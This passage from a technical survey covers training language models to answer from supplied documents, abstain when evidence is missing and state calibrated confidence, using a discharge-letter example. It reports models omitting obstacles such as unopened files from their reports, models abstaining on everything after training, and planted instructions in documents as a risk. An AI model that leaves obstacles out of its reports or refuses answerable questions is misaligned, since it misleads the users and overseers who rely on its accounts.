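FaithEval's counterfactual questions reward answers that follow a false passage, so a score of 92.8% shows that the model usually does this. The score doesn't show whether the model would notice a missing kidney result, because every passage contains an answer. It also doesn't show whether the model would leave "for atrial fibrillation" out of a written reply, because the model only picks an option.

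When the supplied text was true, CopyPasteLLM raised accuracy across three models from 90.3% to 95.7% on unaltered ConFiQA passages and a set of biomedical questions. On a separate set of biomedical questions labelled by people, the benefit depended on how clear the evidence was. Where the annotators had readily agreed, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 84.6% with CopyPasteLLM, compared with 76.8% when it was only prompted to rely on the context. Where they had first disagreed, accuracy fell slightly, from 46.4% with the prompt to 44.9% with CopyPasteLLM, possibly because the text only implied the answer and gave the model little to copy.

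Both the stamped answers and the copied responses contributed to the improvement. Without the stamped answers, accuracy on ConFiQA often fell close to that of the untrained model. In many cases the model's output still contained the right answer, but the model did not select it at the end. Training without the copied responses also gave worse results than the full method. CoCoLex, a decoding method that encourages copying, had a higher median copy share than CopyPasteLLM (98.9% against 84.4%), but its output contained the expected FaithEval answer less often (17.9% of the time against 37.2%). Both hit rates are low partly because FaithEval's answers are long and hard to match exactly.

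### Rewarding answers to synthetic questions

The remaining methods replace DPO with GRPO and an answer-level reward. They differ mainly in how they determine whether an answer relied on the supplied documents.

Si and colleagues trained models on questions with short answers to avoid judging long answers directly. For their method, CANOE, they took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o write passages and questions about them. Some of the 10,000 passages state the answer plainly, and others require the model being trained to link several facts. A third kind mixes in unrelated passages, and a fourth contains a false answer that the model has to give.

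Training on short answers alone with ordinary GRPO went badly. Asked to summarise a passage about a comedy club, one model replied, "Comedy clubs." Si and colleagues therefore developed Dual-GRPO, in which the model writes its reasoning, a long answer and a short answer. The reward is the sum of three scores, each 0 or 1:

- whether the short answer exactly matches the reference;
- whether the model can still find the right short answer when the long answer replaces the passage;
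- whether the output has the required format.

The second score encourages the model to include the relevant fact in a complete sentence, but it doesn't detect additions. For a question about the dose, "The patient takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation" would earn full marks even though the model invented the reason, because a reader can still find the dose.

Long answers improved nevertheless. Si and colleagues used MiniCheck to find answers with at least one unsupported claim.

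| Answers with an unsupported claim, before → after | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| News summaries | 35.8% → 25.6% | 36.6% → 27.6% |
| Simplified text | 22.9% → 15.6% | 42.2% → 13.9% |
| Long answers to questions | 41.5% → 35.1% | 38.8% → 34.8% |

Question answering, the task most like the discharge letter example, improved the least. After training, about a third of the answers still contained a claim that MiniCheck flagged as unsupported by the source.

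CANOE helped more with short answers. It raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 52.0% to 74.6% on FaithEval and from 44.8% to 51.7% on questions with real retrieved passages. Supervised fine-tuning on the same synthetic questions lowered accuracy on the retrieved-passage questions to 21.0%. CANOE did not noticeably reduce the models' ability to answer from memory when they received no passage.

*GLoC-EHR* (2026), which describes a system for reasoning about patient records, uses a test similar to CANOE's second score. The test measures how well the listed evidence predicts the correct answer when the rest of the response is hidden. The developers made it a separate training loss because it favoured shorter lists of evidence when used as a reward.

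### Rewarding answers and citations in two stages

In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) gave citations their own reward. The model gets 0.5 points for a statement that contains a correct answer. It gets another 0.5 if a checker finds that the cited document supports the statement, and loses 0.5 if not. A correct answer with a wrong citation therefore gets nothing, the same as a wrong answer. The model also gets points for using the required format.

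Training had two stages because the model had to learn several things at once. The first stage used 300 questions that the documents answered. The second used 3,000, half of them unanswerable from the documents, and added a reward for declining to answer those. The overall measure, Trust-Score, is the average of three F1 scores, for correct answers, justified refusals and citations. Using both stages improved Trust-Score by an average of 6.8% over the second stage alone and 12.5% over the first alone.

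Training raised Trust-Score by an average of 11.5 points in models that reasoned before answering and 7.0 points in those that didn't, but some models got worse in important ways. Llama 3.1 8B without reasoning answered only 1–4% of questions before training and all of them afterwards. In one test, the documents lacked an answer to 793 of the 1,000 questions, and the trained model answered all 793 when it should have declined.

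Sim and colleagues also compared their method with training on answers generated partly with GPT-4. That training used about 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 17,000 for DPO. The table gives Trust-Score for Qwen3 8B without reasoning.

| Training | Ambiguous questions (ASQA) | Questions with lists of answers (QAMPARI) | Questions needing an explanation (ELI5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GRPO only | 68.8 | 44.0 | 54.7 |
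| GPT-4 data | 68.4 | 60.0 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4 data, then GRPO | 68.5 | 53.4 | 52.0 |

GRPO improved explanations but made lists worse. Sim and colleagues suggest that the strict reward made the model cautious, so it gave only one or two answers when the documents contained more. Such caution would make a patient's medication list incomplete. Across their models, training on GPT-4's answers before using GRPO gave much better results than the reverse order, probably because the model already wrote some answers that earned a reward by the time GRPO began.

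### Comparing answers with and without the evidence

A correctness reward pays the model for a right answer even if it came from memory. CTRL-RAG, from Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, instead measures how much the answer depends on the evidence. The comparison resembles context-aware decoding but takes place during training. A program removes each supporting document in turn and finds the one whose removal makes the answer least likely. It then calculates

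contribution = log probability with all documents − log probability without that document

reward = contribution / √(number of tokens), or 0 if the contribution is below a threshold

Suppose the model gives "Apixaban 5 mg twice daily" a probability of 0.60 with the letter and 0.02 without it. The contribution is the natural logarithm of 30, or 3.4, and the reward for a nine-token answer is 1.1. If the probability without the letter were 0.50, the contribution would be only 0.18 and the reward would be close to zero. The answer is equally faithful in both cases, but the reward depends on how much the letter raises its probability.

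Dividing by the square root of the number of tokens is a compromise. When Tan and colleagues left out the division, the model wrote repetitive answers until it reached the length limit. When they divided by the full number of tokens, the model learned slowly and its answers stopped changing in length.

A model can also rely heavily on a document and still misread it. The version that did best in most tests therefore rescales this reward to between 0 and 1 within each group, then multiplies it by a correctness score of 0 or 1. Tan and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on questions that required combining several documents. They then tested faithfulness with PRGB, a benchmark that uses placeholders to keep models from answering from memory.

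| PRGB accuracy, Qwen3 8B | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 84.7% | 74.1% |
| Correctness reward | 86.7% | 76.6% |
| Likelihood reward | 88.1% | 76.6% |
| Both combined | 89.4% | 77.6% |

The combined reward raised accuracy only 1.0 to 2.7 points above what the correctness reward achieved. Accuracy doesn't measure how many unsupported claims disappeared from longer answers. In a separate test of the larger model, accuracy without documents stayed about the same during training while accuracy with them rose, which suggests that the model got better at using documents without forgetting much.

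The method needs training data that identifies the supporting documents, and scoring each answer with and without those documents slows training. Tan and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty because it worked against the reward, but that penalty is one of the usual ways to keep a model from drifting too far from its starting point.

### Rewarding agreement with a patient's record

Tamo and colleagues apply a checker directly. Their method, EvidenceRL, asks a model to list diagnoses with its reasoning, and the reward is

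reward = format + correctness + 2 × grounding

where each part runs from 0 to 1. For the grounding score, a small entailment model compares the reasoning with each section of the patient's record, such as the physical examination or a scan report. It subtracts the probability that the section contradicts the reasoning from the probability that it supports it. The method keeps only the strongest result, positive or negative, and rescales it.

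If three sections give +0.7, +0.1 and −0.9, the result is −0.9, which becomes a grounding score of 0.05. A serious contradiction can therefore cancel most of the reward. But if the first section gives +0.95 instead, the result is +0.95 and the contradiction has no effect on the score.

Tamo and colleagues trained on 3,700 intensive care cases involving heart disease and tested on 1,000 others. They counted a diagnosis as a hallucination only when it was wrong and the record clearly contradicted it. They also trained models with DPO on pairs of answers ranked only by grounding. The table gives the hallucination rate, followed by F1 for the top three diagnoses.

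| Model | Untrained | DPO on grounding | EvidenceRL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.6%; 37.0 | 7.9%; 38.7 | 2.4%; 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.7%; 38.2 | 9.0%; 39.7 | 4.3%; 53.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.4%; 44.2 | 5.9%; 46.3 | 7.8%; 46.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.4%; 46.5 | 10.2%; 47.9 | 10.6%; 49.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8.5%; 52.2 | 4.4%; 53.1 | 7.0%; 54.9 |

EvidenceRL gave the most accurate diagnoses in every row, but all three Gemma models hallucinated less with DPO. DPO may have had an advantage because its chosen answers could come from stronger models. Supervised fine-tuning did much worse, raising Gemma 3 27B's hallucination rate to 18.0% and cutting its F1 to 36.6.

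The fivefold reduction for the smallest model may be overstated, because the entailment model that supplied the reward also measured the result. With a different checker, Tamo and colleagues measured a drop in hallucinations of only 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points across the five models. The second checker had no medical training, so it may have missed real improvements. But a builder should not expect the larger reduction until an independent checker or a doctor confirms it.

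EvidenceRL also improved results on bar exam questions, where each model received a relevant legal passage. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers that were wrong and contradicted by the evidence fell from 10.3% to 6.0%, and the share that were correct but contradicted by the evidence fell from 12.8% to 4.3%. Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.7%, a change well within the margin of error on such a small test.

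When Tamo and colleagues added the grounding reward to the format and correctness rewards, Llama 3.2 3B's F1 on the cardiac cases fell from 57.5 to 54.5, while its average grounding score rose from 0.56 to 0.77. That trade is probably worthwhile when a doctor has to check the reasoning, but not if only the final diagnosis matters.

### When the supplied text is false

The tests above provide evidence that a model trained to rely on its documents will also rely on false ones. After Context-DPO, Llama 3 8B gave the true answer to only 12.7% of the simplest ConFiQA questions, down from 44.3%. These questions were about well-known subjects, so the model had a good chance of detecting the error in the text.

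Training a model to rely on supplied text does not seem to erase its parametric knowledge, but it makes the model less likely to use that knowledge when it conflicts with a document. CANOE's models could still answer from memory when they received no passage, and Long and colleagues concluded from CopyPasteLLM's internal activity that training had mainly reduced the model's confidence in its parametric knowledge.

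The best response to a false passage is often to report its claim and add a warning. ConFiQA's main score gives no credit for this. The reply "The passage describes Moore as American, but he was English" counts as a failure because it includes the real answer. Context-DPO's training pairs also lack this kind of response, since one answer follows the passage and the other ignores it. A developer could add pairs in which the chosen answer attributes the claim to the passage and notes the conflict, while the rejected answer repeats the claim as fact.

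A correctness reward helps only if the reference answer is true. CANOE's counterfactual questions use the false answer in the passage as the reference, so a model that objects to it loses reward. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that CTRL-RAG may penalise a correct answer that contradicts a mistaken document. Tamo and colleagues assume that the evidence is reliable, and warn that well-cited reasoning can look authoritative even when its conclusion is wrong.

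Deliberately planted text could be more dangerous than these tests suggest. Most of ConFiQA's false passages came from swapping names in true ones, but someone who wants to deceive a model can write a whole document around a false claim or add instructions addressed to the model. Developers should test whether training a model to accept facts from a document also makes it more likely to obey instructions there.

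As with a strict grounding prompt, the risk is small for a hospital's own records or a signed contract and larger for web pages or general medical advice. If a system needs to check whether such advice is sound, the developer should consider using a separate model without this training, because a permissive prompt may not undo the trained model's reliance on the supplied text.

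## Saying that the documents do not contain the answer

A model trained to rely on its documents can follow them when they contain an answer. When they don't, it should abstain, but even strong models in Roig's tests sometimes invented an answer. A system therefore needs a way to detect that an answer is missing, and its training has to reward abstaining more than guessing.

### Settled, partly settled and silent

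A document can settle a question, settle part of it, or be silent.

| Question about the discharge letter | What the letter settles | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| "What dose of apixaban does the patient take?" | All of it | "5 mg twice daily." |
| "On what date is the kidney test due?" | The interval, but not the date | "Two weeks after the letter, which has no date." |
| "Is the patient allergic to penicillin?" | Nothing | "The letter does not mention allergies." |

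A model can easily answer "no" when the documents don't mention the subject. If a patient's notes don't mention allergies and the model replies "no known allergies," the doctor may assume that someone asked the patient. But if the notes say "Aspirin stopped," they do support answering "no" to "Is the patient taking aspirin?"

A system that can only answer or abstain handles a question badly when the documents answer only part of it. The doctor's original question asked for both the dose and the last kidney result. If the system abstains, the doctor doesn't get the dose, and if it answers in full, it has to invent the kidney result. The system should split the question and decide separately whether to answer each part.

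*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of documents as sufficient if some answer is plausible given the information in it. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about where someone was born. The definition doesn't require anyone to know the true answer, so a system can apply it to a new question before replying. It also means that a false document can be sufficient, as when a letter states the wrong dose and the question is what dose the letter gives.

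The model may combine facts from the documents but may not add a fact they lack. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not show where Bob was born, though it would if the documents added that all her children were born there. Joren and colleagues also count inconclusive or contradictory information as insufficient, so two undated letters with different doses of apixaban would not establish the current dose. Dates on the letters might show which dose is current.

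### Testing whether the context is sufficient

To apply the definition automatically, Joren and colleagues gave a language model the question and the documents, without a proposed answer, and asked whether the documents were sufficient. They compared several methods of judging sufficiency on 115 cases that people had labelled. Many of the insufficient sets of documents were closely related to the question and often mentioned its subject.

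| Method | Accuracy | Needs the right answer |
|---|---:|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example | 93.0% | No |
| FLAMe, a smaller model trained to evaluate text | 87.8% | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions only | 87.0% | No |
| An entailment model | 82.6% | Yes |
| Searching the text for the right answer | 80.9% | Yes |

The published figures imply that the best method made eight mistakes: it rejected 4 sufficient contexts and accepted 4 of the 53 insufficient ones, or about 8%. Accepting an insufficient context is the mistake that would allow a fabricated answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024 and newer models may do better, but 115 cases are too few to measure a low error rate precisely.

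FLAMe could not process long inputs, so Joren and colleagues divided the documents into chunks of 1,600 tokens and counted the whole context as sufficient if any one chunk was. This rule fails when the answer needs facts from two chunks. It can also accept an old dose in one chunk when another chunk corrects it.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini's labels to study how models behaved on three sets of general-knowledge questions. When the context was insufficient, the leading models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. Supplying documents made them abstain less. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of questions without documents but 18.6% with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the documents did answer some of the questions. Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of documents may also make a model more confident.

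The models still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Sometimes the whole answer came from what the model had learned in training, and sometimes that knowledge supplied one missing fact in a chain. Other correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and a few cases were rater errors.

Joren and colleagues therefore advise against abstaining whenever the context is insufficient, since a general assistant would lose the correct answers it gives without enough context. For questions about the discharge letter, a strict rule is better: the model should abstain whenever the letter does not support an answer, even if that answer would be correct.

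For general use, they combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate that its answer was right. A simple statistical model used both to predict errors, and the system abstained when the predicted risk was too high. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining facts, Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers were over five percentage points more accurate with this method than with its confidence alone, when it answered about 70% of the questions. With the smaller Gemma 27B on MuSiQue, a harder dataset of the same kind, adding the sufficiency label did not improve accuracy.

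A builder can run the sufficiency test before the model answers, which adds one model call per question. In RAG, a negative result means only that the retrieved passages lack the answer. The system can search again before abstaining. If it still finds nothing, it should report that the search found no answer, not that the collection contains none, because the model has checked only the retrieved passages.

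### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

A sufficiency test adds a safeguard from outside the model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models themselves tend to guess partly because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero.

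Suppose a test asks for the missing creatinine value and the model guesses 88. The guess might have only a 2% chance of matching the patient's real result, but on average it still earns 0.02 points more than saying that the value is missing. If two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains whenever it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will score higher. A developer who selects models by their scores will choose it.

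Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an abstention might earn less than a fair answer containing hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few specialised hallucination tests will not help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

The argument also applies to RAG. Documents raise *p* when they contain the answer, but the scoring still favours a guess when they don't. FaithEval's unanswerable questions and the refusal reward that Sim and colleagues used are exceptions, because both treat abstention as the right answer when the documents don't contain one.

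Kalai and colleagues show that, apart from the effect of scoring, initial training can produce errors on facts that follow no pattern, even if the training text contains no mistakes. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. A particular patient's creatinine level is just as unpredictable and may not appear in the training data at all.

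### The confidence needed to answer

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers by an amount that depends on a chosen confidence threshold, *t*:

- a right answer earns 1 point;
- an abstention earns 0;
- a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points.

A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect

average score from answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Answering scores higher than abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is higher than the threshold *t*.

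At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.) A guess with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20 on average, so the model should abstain. A guess with an 80% chance earns +0.20 on average. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends stating the confidence threshold for answering and the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If the question omits them, a cautious model and a bold one may both be reasonable, and the test merely rewards whichever happens to match the hidden penalty. Stating them lets evaluators check whether a model abstains more as the threshold rises, as a good model should, without requiring it to report its confidence as a number.

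For source-grounded answers, the grader also has to decide what counts as correct. Suppose a letter says that a patient takes apixaban but doesn't say why. A model might be 80% sure that the reason is atrial fibrillation, because that is such a common reason for taking the drug. With a 75% confidence threshold, the model should give that answer if the grader compares it with the patient's actual diagnosis, but abstain if the grader checks whether the letter supports it. A builder who wants faithful answers has to use the second rule.

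Under the three categories, a misspelled clinic name and a tenfold dose error also count as equally wrong. A test for medical use could give dangerous errors a higher penalty. The categories also leave out answers that hedge or ask for clarification, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge are possible.

### Training with three rewards

R-Tuning (2024) uses supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to abstain. The developer finds questions the model cannot answer, replaces their reference answers with "I don't know," and trains on them alongside ordinary examples. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared their own method in *TruthRL* with a version of R-Tuning. To build this version, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the reference answer to "I don't know" if none was correct.

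TruthRL instead uses GRPO with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose the model's four replies to a question are one right answer, one abstention and two wrong answers. Their advantages depend on whether the reward scores the abstention differently from the wrong answers.

| | Right answer | Abstention | Each wrong answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right-or-wrong reward | +1 | −1 | −1 |
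| Advantage | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| TruthRL's reward | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Advantage | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |

The right-or-wrong reward makes abstention less likely, just as it does wrong answers. TruthRL's reward makes abstention more likely in this group, though it reinforces the right answer more strongly. If the group instead contained two right answers, one abstention and one wrong answer, its mean reward would rise above zero and the abstention would get an advantage of −0.30. TruthRL's reward therefore makes abstention more likely whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%.

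Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. They ran the experiment once with retrieved documents and once without, and tested each model on CRAG and three other sets of questions. The table shows Llama's average results as percentages of all questions.

| Llama 3.1 8B | With documents: right / wrong / abstained | Without documents: right / wrong / abstained |
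|---|---:|---:|
| Prompt only | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.1 / 58.9 / 0.0 | 24.8 / 75.2 / 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 40.1 / 48.8 / 11.1 | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 |
| TruthRL | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |

Models trained with the right-or-wrong reward gave the most right answers but almost never abstained, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument. With documents, TruthRL led to 7.8 fewer right answers per 100 questions than this reward, but also 28.9 fewer wrong ones. Compared with prompting alone, it led to more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Without documents, it led to slightly fewer right answers.

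Qwen showed a similar pattern. With documents, TruthRL cut its wrong answers from 46.5% to 14.6%, while its right answers fell from 38.6% to 37.6%. Without documents, wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9% and right ones from 22.7% to 18.6%.

These are large improvements, but the trained models are still unreliable. After TruthRL training, Llama with documents answered about 63% of questions, and 30% of those answers were wrong. A hospital could not use such a model to report doses. Newer and larger models would perform better before training, and testing them would better show what problems remain.

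Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If a wrong answer costs 1 point and an abstention earns *a*, answering pays when

*p* − (1 − *p*) > *a*, or *p* > (1 + *a*) / 2

A higher reward for abstaining therefore raises the confidence needed to answer. The table shows this threshold alongside Llama's results on CRAG with documents. The last two columns give the total score per 100 questions when each wrong answer loses 1 point and when it loses 3. Abstentions score zero in both.

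| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right / wrong / abstained | Score, wrong = −1 | Score, wrong = −3 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 / 26.9 / 15.4 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 / 15.8 / 33.7 | 34.7 | +3.1 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that a reward of zero for abstaining gave the best balance. That result depends on their measure, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and so favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer counts three times as much as a right one, a reward of +0.5 does best and is the only one that scores higher than abstaining on every question. Developers should decide how heavily to weigh wrong answers before choosing the reward.

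TruthRL is also not an exact fit for a source-grounded system, because it rewards any right answer, including one from parametric knowledge that the documents don't support. To teach a model to recognise when the documents don't contain the answer, a developer could reward abstention when the context is insufficient, as Sim and colleagues did.

Wei and colleagues tried a related change, giving +1 for abstaining on questions the model had never answered correctly in the initial 256 attempts. This lowered their average score across the four test sets from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the labels became outdated as the model learned. Labels based on what the documents contain would not become outdated in this way.

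### When a model learns to abstain too much

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar reward on smaller models. None of the experiments used documents, so the results show how the reward affects guessing, not whether a model recognises missing evidence. One set of questions came from MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as an option. The table again gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

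| Reward for abstaining | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| +0.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

When abstaining earned a reward of +0.3, Granite abstained on every question, probably because it was poor at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. Without the "I don't know" option, it was right 46.8% of the time, so answering every question would earn an average of −0.06. A model that can't identify its correct answers would then earn more by always abstaining. Qwen was right 67.5% of the time without the option, so answering every question would earn an average of 0.35, slightly more than the 0.3 for abstaining.

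Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards consistently reduced wrong answers, but the table only partly supports this. Compared with untrained Qwen given the same option, a reward of −0.25 increased wrong answers, and a reward of 0 left them almost unchanged while reducing right answers. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of several points may be due to chance.

In their experiments on open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of problems before training. GRPO therefore had almost no abstentions to reinforce, and after training the model answered every problem, getting 66% right and 34% wrong.

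Jha and colleagues first gave the model examples of abstaining through supervised fine-tuning, with 30% of the reference answers, chosen at random, changed to "I don't know." After GRPO with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the model answered 35% of problems correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%. Compared with GRPO alone, it gave 8 fewer wrong answers per 100 problems but also 31 fewer right ones.

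When the "I don't know" examples were chosen from problems the model had got wrong, the model then got only 21.3% of questions right and 33.7% wrong, although this choice should have worked better. Jha and colleagues suspect there were too many of these examples, because the model abstained about 60% of the time after the supervised stage. They recommend trying a smaller share.

Over-refusal means abstaining when the answer is available. It may not appear until a model is given material unlike its training data. Wei and colleagues tested their CRAG-trained Llama models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model got 83.0% right. The R-Tuning version got 2.4% right and abstained on 91.3%, while the TruthRL version got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%.

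### Detecting both kinds of failure

A test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions, because with only one kind a model could pass by always answering or always abstaining. Pairs of documents work well. For example, a tester can ask for the apixaban dose using the full discharge letter, then delete the first line and ask again. The model should answer the first time and abstain the second. The remaining text should still be closely related to the question, since abstaining may be easy when the document is obviously irrelevant.

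Testers should report two numbers: the share of answerable questions that the system answers correctly, and the share of unanswerable ones on which it abstains. Jha and colleagues use another measure, which they call abstention recall:

abstention recall = abstentions / (abstentions + wrong answers)

This measure can't detect over-refusal. Granite scored 100% after it learned to abstain on everything.

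How often an abstention is correct also depends on the proportion of unanswerable questions in actual use. Suppose a system abstains on 90% of unanswerable questions and wrongly abstains on 15% of answerable ones. If 100 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, it abstains correctly 90 times and wrongly 135 times, so 60% of its reports that the documents lack an answer are wrong. Readers who believed such a report might repeat a blood test whose result was already in the file, and they would soon stop believing the system.

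A system can make an unsupported claim by wrongly saying that the documents do not contain the answer. For example, it should say that a letter does not give the dose only after checking the whole letter. Otherwise, it should say only that it did not find the dose.

Large tests suggest that in 2025 models still erred more often by answering than by abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which included questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models were little better at abstaining, and training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science.

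Reasoning models may detect that a question is unanswerable but not report it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found signs that such models internally distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems but often failed to abstain on the unsolvable ones. If so, some failures come from how the model selects its final answer, and better rewards or instructions could correct them.

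These results cover many kinds of unanswerable question, but the models are now old. Roig's more recent tests are closer to the task of answering from supplied documents, and in them models invented more answers when the documents were very long. Builders should therefore test abstention on documents as long as those the system will receive.

### Missing files and other obstacles

A model working as an agent can also discover partway through a task that a document is unavailable. Suppose a doctor asks it to summarise the discharge letter and the latest blood test, but the blood test file won't open. The model could summarise the letter accurately without mentioning that the blood test was unreadable. Every sentence would be faithful to the letter, but the doctor might conclude that the blood test contained nothing important.

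OpenAI found this kind of omission in two models it released in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the system card's summary that the models were more likely to omit known obstacles, meaning problems they had met but left out of their reports.

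Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A builder can similarly tell a model to list every file it could not open and every part of the task it could not finish. The program that opens the files can also record each failure and add it to the answer, so the builder doesn't have to rely on the model to report missing files.

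## Stating how certain an answer is

When a system gives an uncertain answer instead of abstaining, the reader needs to know how likely the answer is to be right and, if possible, why it is uncertain. The documents may be ambiguous, contradict each other, or support only a weak inference. The model may also have misread them.

| Reason for doubt | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous passage | "Can the patient restart aspirin later?" | "The letter has 'Aspirin stopped' but doesn't make clear whether this is permanent." |
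| Conflicting sources | "What is the current dose of apixaban?" | "The discharge letter gives 5 mg twice daily and a clinic letter gives 2.5 mg. Neither has a date." |
| Weak inference | "Why did the patient stop aspirin?" | "The letter gives no reason. It may be because aspirin and apixaban together raise the risk of bleeding, but that is an inference." |
| Possible misreading | "What dose is on this scanned page?" | "It looks like 5 mg, but the scan is faint. Please check the image." |

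Ambiguity, conflict and missing reasons are problems in the file itself, so a better model can only describe them more clearly. A misreading is harder to describe because the model usually fails to detect it, so the system has to estimate the risk of misreading in some other way.

A passage can also conflict with what the model learned in training. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes answering in two voices when this happens. The model first writes notes on what it knows about the facts in the passage. It then reports separately what the passage states, what the model knows and how the two relate. The notes come first because a model that has already read a passage tends to repeat it. After reading a wrong passage, two open models answered only 8.2% and 12.0% of questions correctly, though they could answer all of them without the passage and were allowed to use their own knowledge.

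### What a confidence figure means

A model can express its uncertainty as a number, but it must be clear what the number refers to. It may give a 99% chance that a letter states a dose of 5 mg, but a lower chance that the patient takes that dose. When a model answers from supplied documents, the more useful number is usually the chance that the documents support the answer.

A model is well calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Researchers often measure miscalibration as expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. Suppose a system states 90% confidence in 60 answers, of which 48 are right, and 50% confidence in 40 answers, of which 20 are right. The gaps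 are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06.

A model that is right 62% of the time and states 62% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, but its figures don't help a doctor decide which answers to check. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

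### Four ways to obtain it

Suppose the patient's file also contains an old list, headed "Medicines before admission," with apixaban at 2.5 mg, and the model mistakes it for the current list every time. This repeated error affects each way of estimating confidence differently.

The way to estimate certainty that takes the least computation is to use the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. These can be low just because the answer could be worded in many ways, and they can be high when the answer is wrong. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes small models that gave every token of a wrong answer a probability above 0.999. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that when a model reasons first, the reasoning usually settles the answer, so the words that follow look almost certain. A model copying "2.5 mg" from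 the wrong list would likely give it a high probability too.

Another way is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and group those with the same meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each one follows from the other. In the version that needs only the text of the answers, the score is

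semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of *p* × log₂ *p*)

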